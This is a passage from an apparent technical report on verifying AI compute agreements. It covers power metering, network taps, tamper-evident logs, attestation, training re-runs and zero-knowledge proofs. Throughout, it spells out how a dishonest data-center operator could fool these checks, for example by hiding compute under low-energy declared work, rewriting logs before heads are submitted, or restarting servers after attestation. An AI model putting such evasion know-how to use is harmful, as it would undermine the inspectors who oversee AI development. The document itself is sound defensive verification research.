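A much simpler check compares the total energy that a job log implies with the total on a meter. Suppose a hall has 4,096 H100s and its own meter. The log for one day lists half of the GPUs as serving users for the full 24 hours and the other half as idle. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that a facility with computing power equal to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, or 1 kilowatt per GPU. Assume an idle GPU and its share of the equipment draw 0.3 kilowatts.

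1. The serving GPUs account for 2,048 × 24 = 49,152 GPU-hours, or 49.2 megawatt-hours (MWh).
2. The idle GPUs account for the same number of hours at 0.3 kilowatts, or 14.7 MWh.
3. The log therefore predicts 63.9 MWh.
4. The meter reads 95 MWh, which is 31 MWh too much.
5. Each idle GPU that was really busy would add 0.7 kilowatts, so the excess corresponds to about 44,000 GPU-hours, or 90% of the time declared idle.

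The check would catch a lie this large, but it could miss smaller ones because the prediction is uncertain. If the prediction could be wrong by 10%, an operator could run about 380 of the idle GPUs all day without being noticed.

A careful operator could hide much more by making the declared work use less energy than the inspector expects. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much more, using measurements from A100s, an older Nvidia GPU. One operation in a 16-bit number format took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers being multiplied, because zeros make fewer transistors switch. The lowest-energy operation measured, in an 8-bit format, added only about 0.51 picojoules.

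The inspector has to allow for expensive declared work, so an operator who does it cheaply can spend the difference on hidden work:

$$C_{\text{hidden}} \le \frac{(r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}})\,C_{\text{declared}} + \Delta E}{r_{\text{hidden}}}$$

Here $C$ is a number of operations, $r$ is the energy per operation and $\Delta E$ is the uncertainty in the energy the GPU uses for everything else. Suppose the declared work takes up 42% of the GPU's 16-bit capacity. The first term then allows hidden work of 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51, or about 0.90 of that capacity. The second adds 0.26, for a total of 1.16. This hidden work fits in the remaining 58% of the time because 8-bit operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The meter reading therefore can't rule out hidden work greater than the GPU's full 16-bit capacity.

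The 1.16 figure is a worst case, partly because it assumes the hidden work consists of useless multiplications by zero. But Kimpson and colleagues also built a real schedule that hid 0.41 of the GPU's capacity while using the same energy as an honest run. If the inspector could assume hidden training would use 16-bit numbers, the worst case would fall to 0.66.

Rerunning the declared work on the inspector's own hardware would reduce the limit to 0.34, but only if the inspector knew the clock speed of the operator's GPU. Otherwise the limit stays at about 1, and nobody yet has a deployable way to measure clock speed from outside. To reach the lowest figure, 0.059, the inspector must also assume that hidden work uses as much energy per operation as two transformer configurations in the tests, and that the GPU never cooled down to its lowest idle power.

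### Comparing network traffic with declared code

Energy and current show only the physical effects of a program. A network tap copies the data that machines send each other, so it could allow a more direct comparison with the declared code. One kind of tap is an optical splitter, which diverts some of the light in a fiber cable. The comparison could work as follows:

1. The tap computes hashes of the traffic and sends them to the inspector. The operator keeps the traffic itself.
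2. The inspector picks a moment, and the operator supplies the declared code and the stored data for it.
3. A small cluster that both sides trust checks that the data matches the hashes, runs the code and works out what should have crossed the network.
4. The inspector looks for differences, such as gradients exchanged during a job declared as inference.

A tap close enough to the GPU could also record the kernels that the server loads onto it. The inspector would compile the declared source code and compare the result with the recorded kernels. This might expose an attention kernel that secretly updates weights, provided the inspector used the same compiler and settings as the operator. Taps like this are harder to add to existing machines, and Baker and colleagues think the strongest versions would require new hardware next to the chips.

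They also list the analysis as an open problem. Nobody had shown how to use the data passing between chips, including kernels, to confirm that a cluster ran only the work its operator claimed. Since then, researchers have made more progress on capturing traffic than on interpreting it. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) cites prototypes of physical taps from the groups Ulyssean and Amodo.

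*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) presents a detailed design for hashing everything that enters or leaves a data center. Optical splitters let the operator check that the inspector receives only hashes, so neither side has to trust a processor that the other side built. The inspector can then ask to see randomly chosen records. If the operator misreports a fraction $p$ of all records, the chance of finding at least one false record in $k$ checks is $1-(1-p)^k$. With 3,200 checks, an inspector would have a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreported one record in a thousand.

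This tap sits at the edge of the data center, so it could help stop an operator from sending out a secretly trained model, but it wouldn't show the training itself. Cankaya and colleagues leave taps on the internal network for later work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a system whose taps would identify each forward pass and the hardware that ran it. Trusted machines would repeat the computation. The problem that Baker and colleagues described still seems unsolved.

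The amount of traffic is much easier to interpret than its content. Sarbakysh and Moskvin compared workloads on two servers with two A100s each. Training sent about 1 GB per second between the servers, while inference sent about 10 kB. They also tried DiLoCo, a method in which each server trains separately for many steps before they combine results. With 500 steps between exchanges, total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The exchanges still caused bursts of 150 to 200 MB per second, far above the 1 MB limit the researchers proposed.

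They didn't test reinforcement learning or adapters, which may need much less traffic between servers. Loading a model for inference also briefly exceeded the limit, so the rule would need an exception. Their monitor ran on the machines it was checking, and they acknowledge that an operator could easily fake its reports, a weakness that a physical tap would remove.

### From one GPU to a cluster

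The experiments with current probes used a single GPU, and some of their results would be harder to manage at scale. At a rate of one alarm in 8.8 hours per GPU, 4,096 GPUs with a probe each would raise about 460 alarms an hour. The reference would also have to grow, because a real operator might serve dozens of models under changing loads. Almusaddar and colleagues warn that methods which compare a GPU's signals with a trusted recording are fragile and sensitive to interference. The probes may also be hard to attach, because GPUs in large training clusters usually draw power through the board they sit on instead of a separate cable.

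One meter for a whole cluster would be simpler, but it would measure a different signal. In synchronized training, thousands of GPUs calculate together and then exchange data together, so their combined power rises and falls once per step. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, explain that a single GPU doesn't show this pattern well because it has no other GPUs to exchange data with. On one busy A100, power varied with the training steps by only about 0.4%.

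They therefore tested their method on simulated data. Their software, which follows the rhythm as it drifts, detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needs to take only two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second. The software looked for rhythms of 0.3 to 1.7 steps per second. The sixty-day job, at 0.25 steps per second, would fall just below that range, but an inspector could widen it.

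Only one of the eight disguises tested worked well. It greatly varied the amount of work in each step. Its strongest version hid training in 73% of the five-minute periods, but over a full day the software still caught 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per day. The disguise didn't slow the GPUs, but in tests with a 30-million-parameter model, training needed 93% more compute to reach the same loss.

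Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real multi-GPU facility, and they designed the simulated inference themselves. Servers that process large batches of prompts may have a similar rhythm and set off false alarms. An operator could also install batteries that charge and discharge with every step, so that the meter records a steady load. Data centers may install such equipment anyway to protect the electricity grid, in which case the inspector would need a meter between the batteries and the GPUs.

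## Making logs and software stacks hard to alter unnoticed

An energy meter can contradict a job log only if the operator can't change the log afterwards. In the earlier example, the log listed 2,048 GPUs as idle on a day when the meter read 31 MWh more than the log could explain. An operator who could still edit the scheduler's database might relist most of those GPUs as serving users. Cryptography can make such edits detectable. Related methods make it possible to check which software a server has loaded, which gives the inspector some reason to trust the program that writes the log.

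### Hashes and hash chains

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. An operator who gives an inspector the hash of a job record is therefore committed to that record. If the operator later hands over a different record, the inspector can hash it and see that the two hashes don't match.

A hash doesn't always keep the record secret, though. Job records are predictable, so an inspector could hash every plausible combination of user, size and start time until one matched. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it.

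A hash chain also fixes the order of the records. Each new hash covers the new entry and the previous hash:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is entry $i$, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two pieces of data end to end. If the operator alters entry 300 of 1,000, every hash from the 300th onward changes, including the last one, called the head. An inspector with a copy of the old head would see that the new head doesn't match it.

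Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, combined a hash chain with a secret key that changes after every entry. An earlier version of the paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives the example of an electronic wallet that connects to its bank only occasionally. The wallet and the bank start with the same key, $A_0$. For each entry, the wallet does the following:

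1. It encrypts the entry and adds it to the hash chain.
2. It uses the current key, $A_j$, to calculate an authentication code for the new head.
3. It replaces the key with its hash, $A_{j+1} = H(A_j)$, and erases the old one.

Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so a thief who takes over the wallet at noon can't recover the keys needed to forge the morning's entries. The thief can delete those entries, but the bank will notice the gap the next time the wallet connects. Entries written after noon have no protection, because the thief then controls what the wallet records.

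This method would suit a cloud provider worried about hackers. It does much less against a dishonest operator, who controls the machine from the first entry and could keep all the old keys, then use them to rewrite the entire log with valid codes. Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that machines record each other's heads, which would help if the machines belonged to different companies. Otherwise, the inspector needs a recent copy of the head.

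### Proving that a job is in the log

A hash chain is slow to check because the inspector has to work through the entries one after another. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) estimates that proving one event was in a log of 80 million might require 800 MB of data with a hash chain, while the paper's own design needed 3 KB.

The design uses a Merkle tree, which hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until only one hash is left. This is the tree for a log of eight jobs:

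```
                R8
            /        \
         R4            S
        /  \          /  \
       P    Q        T    U
      / \  / \      / \  / \
     1  2  3  4    5  6  7  8
```

The top hash, R8, is the root and serves as the head of the log. To prove that job 3 is in the log, the operator supplies its record, the hash of job 4, and the hashes P and S. The inspector hashes job 3's record and combines the result with job 4's hash to get Q, combines P with Q to get R4, and combines R4 with S. If the result is R8, job 3 was in the log when the operator handed over that root.

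Doubling the number of jobs adds only one hash to the proof. A proof for a log of about one million jobs ($2^{20}$ = 1,048,576) needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A proof for the 14 million jobs in the ASI trace would need at most 24 hashes.

The inspector can also use the tree to check that entries have only been added to the log. Suppose the inspector received R4 when the log had four jobs and R8 when it had eight. The operator supplies S, and the inspector checks that R4 and S combine to give R8. If they do, the first four entries haven't changed. The proof is longer when the old log doesn't fill exactly one branch of the tree. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives an example in which a log grows from three entries to seven and the proof takes four hashes. The maximum for a log of $n$ entries is $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 1$ hashes, which is 21 for a million jobs.

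Crosby and Wallach also let each point in the tree carry a summary of the entries below it. In a cluster's log, the summary could be the largest number of GPUs used by any job on that branch. An inspector who wanted every job above 256 GPUs could then skip the branches with only smaller jobs, without trusting the operator to find the large ones. The operator could write a false summary, but would risk being caught whenever the inspector checked a job on that branch. The same technique lets an operator delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else, which matters because clusters routinely clear out old records.

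Speed shouldn't be a problem. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, while ASI averaged less than one new job per second.

### Why the inspector needs each head promptly

*RFC 9162* specifies Certificate Transparency, a system that uses Merkle trees to protect websites. A browser recognizes a genuine website by its certificate, which a certification authority issues. A careless or corrupt authority could issue one to an impostor, so public logs list certificates for website owners to check. According to the publisher Feisty Duck, many of these logs contain more than two billion certificates, and a newer type of log costs about $10,000 a year to run. Proving that a log of two billion certificates includes a particular one takes at most 31 hashes, or about 1 KB.

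With Certificate Transparency, browsers can reject a certificate without a log's signed timestamp, so certificate authorities have a strong reason to log every certificate. An ordinary cluster has no equivalent check. Its GPUs run a job whether or not anyone has logged it, and a job that the operator never enters leaves no gap in the tree.

The operator could also keep two different logs and show each to different people. Laurie and colleagues warn that a dishonest log operator can do this, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. If a national regulator and a foreign inspector both receive heads, they should compare the ones they were given.

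Inspectors also need a plan for keeping the records. The certification authority Let's Encrypt announced that it would shut down its older Certificate Transparency logs on 28 February 2026 (Aas 2025, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*). An operator shouldn't be free to close a log while an inspector still has questions about it.

The delay before the operator hands over a head matters even more. Suppose an operator hands one over once a month, and on 2 March it starts training on GPUs that its log lists as idle. On 20 March it learns that the inspector has questioned its electricity use. The operator can rewrite the entries, rebuild the tree and hand over a new head on 31 March, and every later proof will succeed. If it had to hand over a head every hour, it would have at most an hour to rewrite an entry before a head covered it. Hourly heads for the sixty-day job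 would total about 46 KB.

Schneier and Kelsey suggest that, without a network link, someone could start a log by reading a hash shortened to 20 digits over the phone. A dishonest operator could defeat this by preparing two versions of the log and varying them until their shortened hashes matched, which takes only about ten billion attempts. The inspector would need the full SHA-256 hash, which can be 78 digits long.

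These measures don't ensure that an entry is true. If the operator records a training run as "ocean-ensemble" within the first hour, the tree will preserve the false name. The inspector still benefits, because the operator can't withdraw the claim when the power readings contradict it.

A mismatched hash doesn't prove cheating, because it could also come from a software fault or a cosmic ray flipping a bit, as Cankaya points out in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. The log won't deter anyone if inspectors excuse every mismatch as a fault, but treating every fault as a violation could destroy the agreement. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to test the system for typical errors and agree in advance how to investigate them.

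### How a server shows what it has loaded

A tamper-evident log is more convincing if the inspector knows which program wrote it. Remote attestation, the signed report of loaded software mentioned earlier, can provide this evidence. IETF's *RFC 9334*, from the organization that develops internet standards, gives the example of a bank's computer that refuses transactions with systems not known to be in good condition. On a typical server, the process works like this:

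1. When the server starts, built-in code hashes the next program before running it. That program hashes the one after it, and so on until the operating system has loaded. Engineers call this measured boot.
2. Each hash goes to a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip. Software can't simply overwrite the TPM's registers. The TPM combines each new hash $m$ with the register's old value $r$, so that $r \leftarrow H(r \,\|\, m)$. The register is therefore the head of a hash chain.
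3. The inspector sends a fresh random number as a challenge.
4. The TPM signs the register values and the challenge with a private key that software can't read. The manufacturer's certificate shows that the key belongs to a genuine TPM.
5. The inspector checks the signature and compares the register values with those that approved software would produce.

The challenge stops the operator from resending an old report. Measured boot records unapproved software but doesn't stop it from starting. Secure boot, a stricter method, blocks system software that lacks an approved signature.

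Linux can continue the measurements after the operating system has started. Its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) hashes files as the server uses them, according to rules that the administrator sets. IMA keeps a list of these hashes and extends a TPM register, usually number 10, with each one (IMA documentation, *IMA and EVM Concepts*). The inspector gets the list and the signed register value, then replays the list until the calculated value matches the signed one (IMA documentation, *IMA Event Log*). A server that runs for weeks can send only the measurements made since the last request (Linux kernel documentation, *IMA Measurements Export and Delete*).

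IMA can also compare a file's hash with a known good value, a separate feature that Red Hat's *Enhancing security with the kernel integrity subsystem* calls appraisal. The open-source project Keylime combines IMA with a TPM so that administrators can check many servers remotely. According to Intel, Keylime can also deliver secret data securely and revoke trust in a server.

The administrator's rules determine which files IMA records. Under some rules, it records the Python interpreter but not the script the interpreter reads, so an inspector would learn little more than from a job record that lists the program as "Python".

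### Extending attestation to a cluster

The sixty-day job runs on 512 servers and 4,096 GPUs, so each round of checks would involve 4,608 signed reports if every server and GPU sent one. The inspector would also have to check the software that connects the servers and GPUs.

| Part of the cluster | What the inspector could check | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Server firmware and operating system | TPM report | A restart with other software after the check |
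| Scheduler | Hashes of the program and its settings | Jobs that someone starts without the scheduler |
| Container image | Hash in the job record and in the server's own measurements | Code that the program loads later |
| GPU driver | Hash recorded when the operating system loads it | Any kernel that the approved driver runs |
| GPU | Report signed by the GPU | The model, data and purpose of the job |

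The operator might start the approved system, answer the challenge, and then restart the server with different software. TPM reports include a count of restarts, which would make this easier to notice. Baker and colleagues also suggest sending challenges at random times with short deadlines, and using electricity meters to check whether a server ran continuously.

They describe another trick in which the operator adds chips without the required software to a cluster of compliant ones. The added chips could exchange data without logging it. To prevent this, each chip could require a valid certificate from the chips it works with, or the main processor could include every chip's identity in its signed report.

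Nvidia's data-center GPUs have supported attestation since the H100. Each GPU has its own key and can sign a report on its firmware and security settings. Verification software then compares the report with reference values that Nvidia publishes. A match shows that a genuine GPU is running known firmware, but not whether the GPU is training a model, because the same firmware runs the kernels for both training and inference.

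Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a consumer service that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, uses attestation. Apple lists the measurements of its server software in a public append-only log, and a customer's device sends a request only to servers that prove they are running a listed version. Apple also publishes software images so outside researchers can look for flaws.

This gives customers good evidence that their requests go to software that outsiders can examine. They still have to trust Apple's hardware and keys, and the published software may contain undiscovered flaws. The system also provides no evidence about Apple's other servers. A company could offer the same guarantee for its public service while secretly training a model on other machines.

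Attestation may be most useful for showing which model a service is running. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes this as feasible with current methods and commercially valuable. Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that would sign a model's outputs to link them to a particular set of weights. Customers could then tell whether they were using the version that outside evaluators had tested.

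### The limits of approved software

Even if an inspector approved Linux, Python, PyTorch and Nvidia's driver, the operator could still use them to run almost any AI program. To connect an attestation report to a particular job, the inspector would also need hashes of the scripts, settings and model files, and some assurance that the program didn't load anything else.

Frequent updates make an approved list hard to maintain. Engineers may change training code several times a day. Security updates are even more awkward, because waiting for an inspector's approval would leave a known flaw unpatched. A workable compromise might be to approve only the system software in advance and log hashes of everything above it for the inspector to examine later.

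A smaller system would need fewer updates and be easier to examine. Linux has millions of lines of code, and researchers have found more than 1,000 security flaws in it in recent years. Baker and colleagues suggest using a stripped-down operating system under a small hypervisor, which might have only tens of thousands of lines. Researchers might be able to prove mathematically that such a system has certain security properties.

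Flaws in the chips would undermine all of this. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to break the security of an Intel TPM that had a high security certification, and Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for this kind of protection. Software updates can fix some flaws, but others remain until the chips are replaced. Replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-center GPUs Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

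Researchers with physical access to servers have defeated commercial protections. In 2025, Intel and AMD both said their protections did not cover such attacks. That is understandable for a cloud service with guarded buildings, but under an agreement the operator owns the building and so has physical access to the servers. *AViD Workshop 2026* suggests protective enclosures that would prevent or at least record tampering. It also reports that confidential computing, which encrypts data while a chip is using it and can attest to the software, isn't usually practical for the largest models, whose weights take several terabytes.

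### Signed certificates for each workload

Baker and colleagues propose going beyond a list of approved software. Under their plan for hardware-backed workload certificates, the cluster's own chips would sign a statement of how they had produced a model or an output. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Secure boot ensures that every chip runs system software that the inspector has approved.
2. The operator loads a job and declares whether it is training or inference, and which parts of memory will hold the weights and data.
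3. The system software checks the declaration against the code and the data moving through the cluster. In training, for example, the chips should repeatedly combine gradients for the declared weights.
4. The chips sign a certificate with the result, or with a record that the inspector can test later.
5. Protected storage counts the certificates, so that the operator can't quietly delete one.

For the sixty-day job, a certificate might contain hashes of the code, data, starting weights and final weights, along with the number of GPU-hours. It would be much stronger evidence than a scheduler record, because a user who renamed the job would still get a certificate showing that it was training.

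A limited version already exists as open-source software. The third step is probably the hardest, because an operator could disguise weights as ordinary data or hide them in output that looks harmless. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. They also doubt that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are strong enough, and recommend building other checks that don't depend on those features.

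### Whether rival states would trust the same chips

The value of a signature depends on who could have obtained the key. If an American inspector checked Nvidia GPUs in China, the inspector might trust the signatures, but the Chinese operator might worry about hidden functions in the chips. If a Chinese inspector checked the same GPUs in the United States, the American government might be able to pressure Nvidia into helping produce false reports.

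Cankaya concludes that AI verification researchers should largely give up on building processors that two rival states can both trust. Specialists in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build mutually trusted electronics and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya also cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the impurities that control how its silicon conducts electricity. The layout stayed the same, so the change was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

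Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about inspecting chips. An inspector could select some at random, strip them down one layer at a time and compare each layer with the published design. Modern chips have up to 100 layers, but technicians could speed up the work by stripping many copies to different depths at once. Baker and colleagues cite research suggesting that such inspection can reveal even sabotage of a chip's analog circuits. The inspector would also have to check the design itself for deliberate weaknesses, and put software updates under the control of keys that the chip maker can't use.

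Part of this disagreement is about time. Baker and colleagues think trustworthy chips might be possible eventually, after a major effort and perhaps the replacement of millions of GPUs. Cankaya wants a system that inspectors could add to existing data centers within weeks or months. For an agreement on that timescale, Cankaya's argument is stronger. *AViD Workshop 2026* similarly judges that reports from trusted hardware inside an adversary's data center are unlikely to be enough on their own. Attestation could still work well between a cloud company and its tenants, or between allies that trust the same chip maker.

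Cankaya's alternative is for each side to bring its own processors. Fiber splitters would send the same data to both sets, and the system would release a result only if both produced it. Both sides would need to trust only simple parts such as the splitters, which they could examine under a microscope. The inspector would receive signed hashes from network taps, much like the heads of a log, except that the operator wouldn't control the device that produced them. The design avoids trusting a chip maker, but it would require much tighter physical security, with guards, cameras and regular inspections to ensure that no data went around the taps.

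## Checking a declared run by repeating part of it

In Cankaya's design, two sets of processors check a computation while it happens. Checking a small part of it afterwards takes less computation. If an operator says that certain batches of data turned one checkpoint into the next, an inspector with the same code, data and type of GPU can repeat those steps and see whether they get the same weights.

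### Committing to a training transcript

Shavit proposed this kind of check for AI agreements in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* The operator commits to the training transcript described earlier, including the random seed and the order of the data, by handing over its hashes. The check then works like this:

1. The inspector randomly picks some segments. Each starts at a checkpoint $W_i$ and ends at the next saved one, $W_{i+k}$, which is $k$ training steps later.
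2. The operator loads the data and checkpoints for those segments into a trusted cluster, a group of GPUs that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.
3. The cluster checks the files against the hashes, trains for $k$ steps from $W_i$, and gets its own result, $W'_{i+k}$.
4. The segment passes if the two results are close enough:

$$\lVert W_{i+k} - W'_{i+k} \rVert_2 < \varepsilon$$

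The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance.

A segment that passes shows that the declared steps lead from one checkpoint to the next, but not that the GPUs under inspection did the work. The operator could submit the transcript of a harmless run from another building. To address this, Shavit proposes having each chip's firmware pause at random moments and hash the weights in the chip's memory. The operator must later produce a transcript that leads to those weights. If the pauses were predictable, the operator could swap in harmless weights just before each one.

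Inspectors would also examine a random sample of chips for tampering. Shavit calculates that 771 inspections a year among an owner's 100,000 H100s would give a 90% chance of catching a run well above $10^{25}$ operations within 30 days of its end. Covering ten million faster chips worldwide would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. However, the chips would need firmware that the operator couldn't replace.

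### How many segments to check

The formula used earlier for spot checks of network records also works for segments. If a fraction $f$ of the segments is false, $n$ random checks find at least one false segment with probability $1 - (1 - f)^n$. With $f$ = 1% and $n$ = 300, this is about 95%. The checkpoint rule suggested earlier keeps one pair per day, which allows only 60 checks in 60 days. Those checks would have a 95% chance of catching an operator who faked 5% of the segments, but only a 45% chance of catching one who faked 1%.

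The sixty-day job has 4,320 segments of 20 minutes each. Repeating 300 of them would take about 410,000 GPU-hours (7% of the original run), which is 33 days on a trusted cluster of 512 GPUs. Repeating 300 single steps would take only about 1,400 GPU-hours, but the operator would need to have saved the weights before and after every step the inspector might pick.

The formula assumes that the inspector chooses segments at random after the operator has committed to the whole transcript, and that a false segment always fails the check. If only half of false segments failed, the inspector would catch the operator 78% of the time with 300 checks and would need about 600 to get back to 95%.

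Random checks are poor at finding a single false segment. An operator could train a stronger model elsewhere and swap in its weights at one point in the transcript, and an inspector making 300 random checks would find that segment only 7% of the time. The inspector should therefore also test every pair of neighboring checkpoints for the suspicious jumps described earlier and repeat any segment that contains one. Testing for jumps doesn't require any training to be rerun.

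*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests applying re-runs to everything a data center does. The operator would keep a registry of what each chip does, and the inspector would verify parts of it. The operator would then have to show that too few chip-hours were left over for a violation.

Records A and B, the two invented job records, total 6.9 million GPU-hours. Suppose the inspector picks 300 segments from them, with every GPU-hour equally likely to be chosen, and all 300 pass. If 1% or more of the hours had been false, the inspector would have had at least a 95% chance of detecting it. One percent is 69,000 GPU-hours, enough for about $10^{23}$ operations. The European Commission uses that figure as a guide to which models count as general-purpose. Meta used about 380 times as many operations to train its largest Llama 3 model.

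This argument works only if the inspector also times the re-runs. If re-running a segment produces the right weights in half the declared time, the other half is unexplained. Another obstacle is that the re-runs need a cluster both sides trust. *Mechanisms* calls such infrastructure "a tall order" and lists it among the things that need an early start.

### Forged transcripts

Repeating segments was originally a way to settle disputes over who owned a model. In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, in which the person who trained a model uses the transcript to support a claim of ownership. A thief who had only the finished weights and the unordered data would have to invent a transcript. The inspector repeats a few segments, chosen by a rule of thumb. According to Shavit, later researchers found forgeries that could pass this check.

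Unlike a thief, the suspect under an AI agreement has the true transcript to work from and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than the original run cost. A transcript therefore needs to be faithful, meaning that following it produces the declared weights, and unique, meaning that no substantially different transcript would also pass.

Re-runs test whether a transcript is faithful, but they are much weaker evidence that it is unique. Shavit's formal goal covers both. The check must accept true transcripts with high probability and take the inspector no more than $J$ time. Any forgery with substantially different data or settings must take the operator at least $F$. The aim is to make $J$ small and $F$ more than any operator would pay. Shavit left finding a provably secure scheme as an open problem and suggested several partial defenses:

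- **Known starting weights.** The operator generates the initial weights from a short seed with a standard program. Otherwise it could present one long run as several short ones, each supposedly starting from random weights.
- **Early commitment.** The operator commits to its data and settings before training starts. It can't then design data to fit the final weights, because they don't exist yet. This doesn't suit reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of the data during the run.
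- **Secret tests.** The inspector keeps some tests secret, so the operator has to commit to a transcript without knowing everything it must pass.

A related idea is proof of training data, meaning any procedure that shows which data produced a model. The memorization test mentioned earlier could help, because a checkpoint that hasn't memorized the latest declared batches is suspicious.

### Why honest re-runs give different numbers

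Computers round the result of nearly every calculation, so the order of additions can change the total. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which the computer rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 has no effect either. If it adds the two 1s first, it gets 258. A GPU splits a long sum among many threads, which can finish in a different order from run to run.

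Each training step starts from the results of the last, so small differences between the original run and the repeat grow, and the tolerance $\varepsilon$ has to increase with the number of steps in a segment. If the tolerance is too tight, honest operators fail. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per segment, 300 checks would have a 95% chance of raising at least one alarm against an honest operator, the same as their chance of catching an operator who had faked 1% of the segments. If the tolerance is too loose, an operator can change the training slightly and still pass.

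The alternative is to fix the order of the arithmetic so that re-runs match exactly. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that this slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6 to 8.2%. The slowdown can be far greater when engineers split each layer across several GPUs, as they often do with large models. Fixing the order of the sums that those GPUs exchange cut the speed of the exchange by 64 to 89%.

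Inference is easier to repeat because one reply doesn't change the weights for the next. The inspector can also run the prompt and the finished reply through the model together, which is faster than generating the reply again. But ordinary servers can give inconsistent results. Voss (2026), in *Quantization's 75% Output Divergence Threatens LLM Trust*, describes a paper by Aditi Patodiya on models that use software tools. The models' outputs diverged 36.2% of the time, and 75.0% when the weights were rounded to four bits. The main cause was prefix caching, in which a server reuses stored results when a prompt begins like an earlier one. Turning it off made the outputs identical.

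A forum commenter discussing *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* ran the same inference jobs repeatedly and found true randomness only where parallel operations updated the same value in varying order. The commenter also says that the inference code for DeepSeek's V4 model gives the same results even when the server groups requests differently. An inspector could therefore reasonably require repeated inference to match the original output exactly, provided the operator records the software version, settings and cache state.

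### Proofs that need no trusted cluster

A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator show that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. Here the statement might be "the weights with this fingerprint produced this reply to this prompt". The operator's software turns the model's calculations into a large set of equations and commits to all the intermediate values. It must then answer random challenges about those values, and would almost certainly fail if any were false. Freivalds' algorithm, the random test of matrix multiplication described earlier, works similarly. The proof contains the evidence, so the inspector can check it on an ordinary computer.

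The drawback has been the computing time needed to make the proofs, which fell sharply in 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof of this model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve needs about nine seconds on one H100.

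FlashProve still uses far more GPU time than ordinary inference. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports about 72 times the GPU time of vLLM on eight H100s across the test runs, and 94 times at the heaviest load. The operator first spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights, and that commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. Each proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads.

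Proving everything in Record B would take 72 times as much GPU time as the original run, or 94 million GPU-hours instead of 1.3 million. But an inspector needs proofs for only a sample. FlashProve makes its proofs after the server has replied, so the operator could commit to all its requests and replies and then prove 300 that the inspector picked. If the service ran Maverick, those 300 proofs would take one H100 about 47 minutes. The operator also couldn't easily pad the log with invented replies, because nearly all the logged replies would have to be real outputs of the declared model.

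According to Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, a FlashProve request can have at most 1,024 tokens, while prompts and reasoning models' answers are often much longer. The FlashProve team proved the protocol's security guarantees in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but Pogorelec notes that this doesn't ensure that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match. A proof shows which weights produced a reply, but not which GPU ran them or what else that GPU did, so the inspector would still have to compare the declared number of tokens with what the hardware could have processed.

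Some researchers accept weaker proofs to save time. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) record a model's intermediate values in a Merkle tree and open only the entries along randomly chosen paths. They tested this on models including Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and it took far less time than a full proof, which takes minutes. Bing-Jyue Chen said in a talk covered by *AViD Workshop 2026* that the gap between full proofs and ordinary inference had narrowed over two years. The workshop report describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

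### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Proving training is much harder. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite VeriLoRA, a system that took about 250 seconds to prove one step of adapter training on a 13-billion-parameter model. It also proves a version of the calculation in exact arithmetic, without the rounding that GPUs do. They think this is acceptable for inference but not for training, where the aim is to prove what the GPUs actually calculated. Their own design, published in June 2026, works differently:

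1. Before training, the operator publishes a hash that covers the model's design, the dataset and the initial weights.
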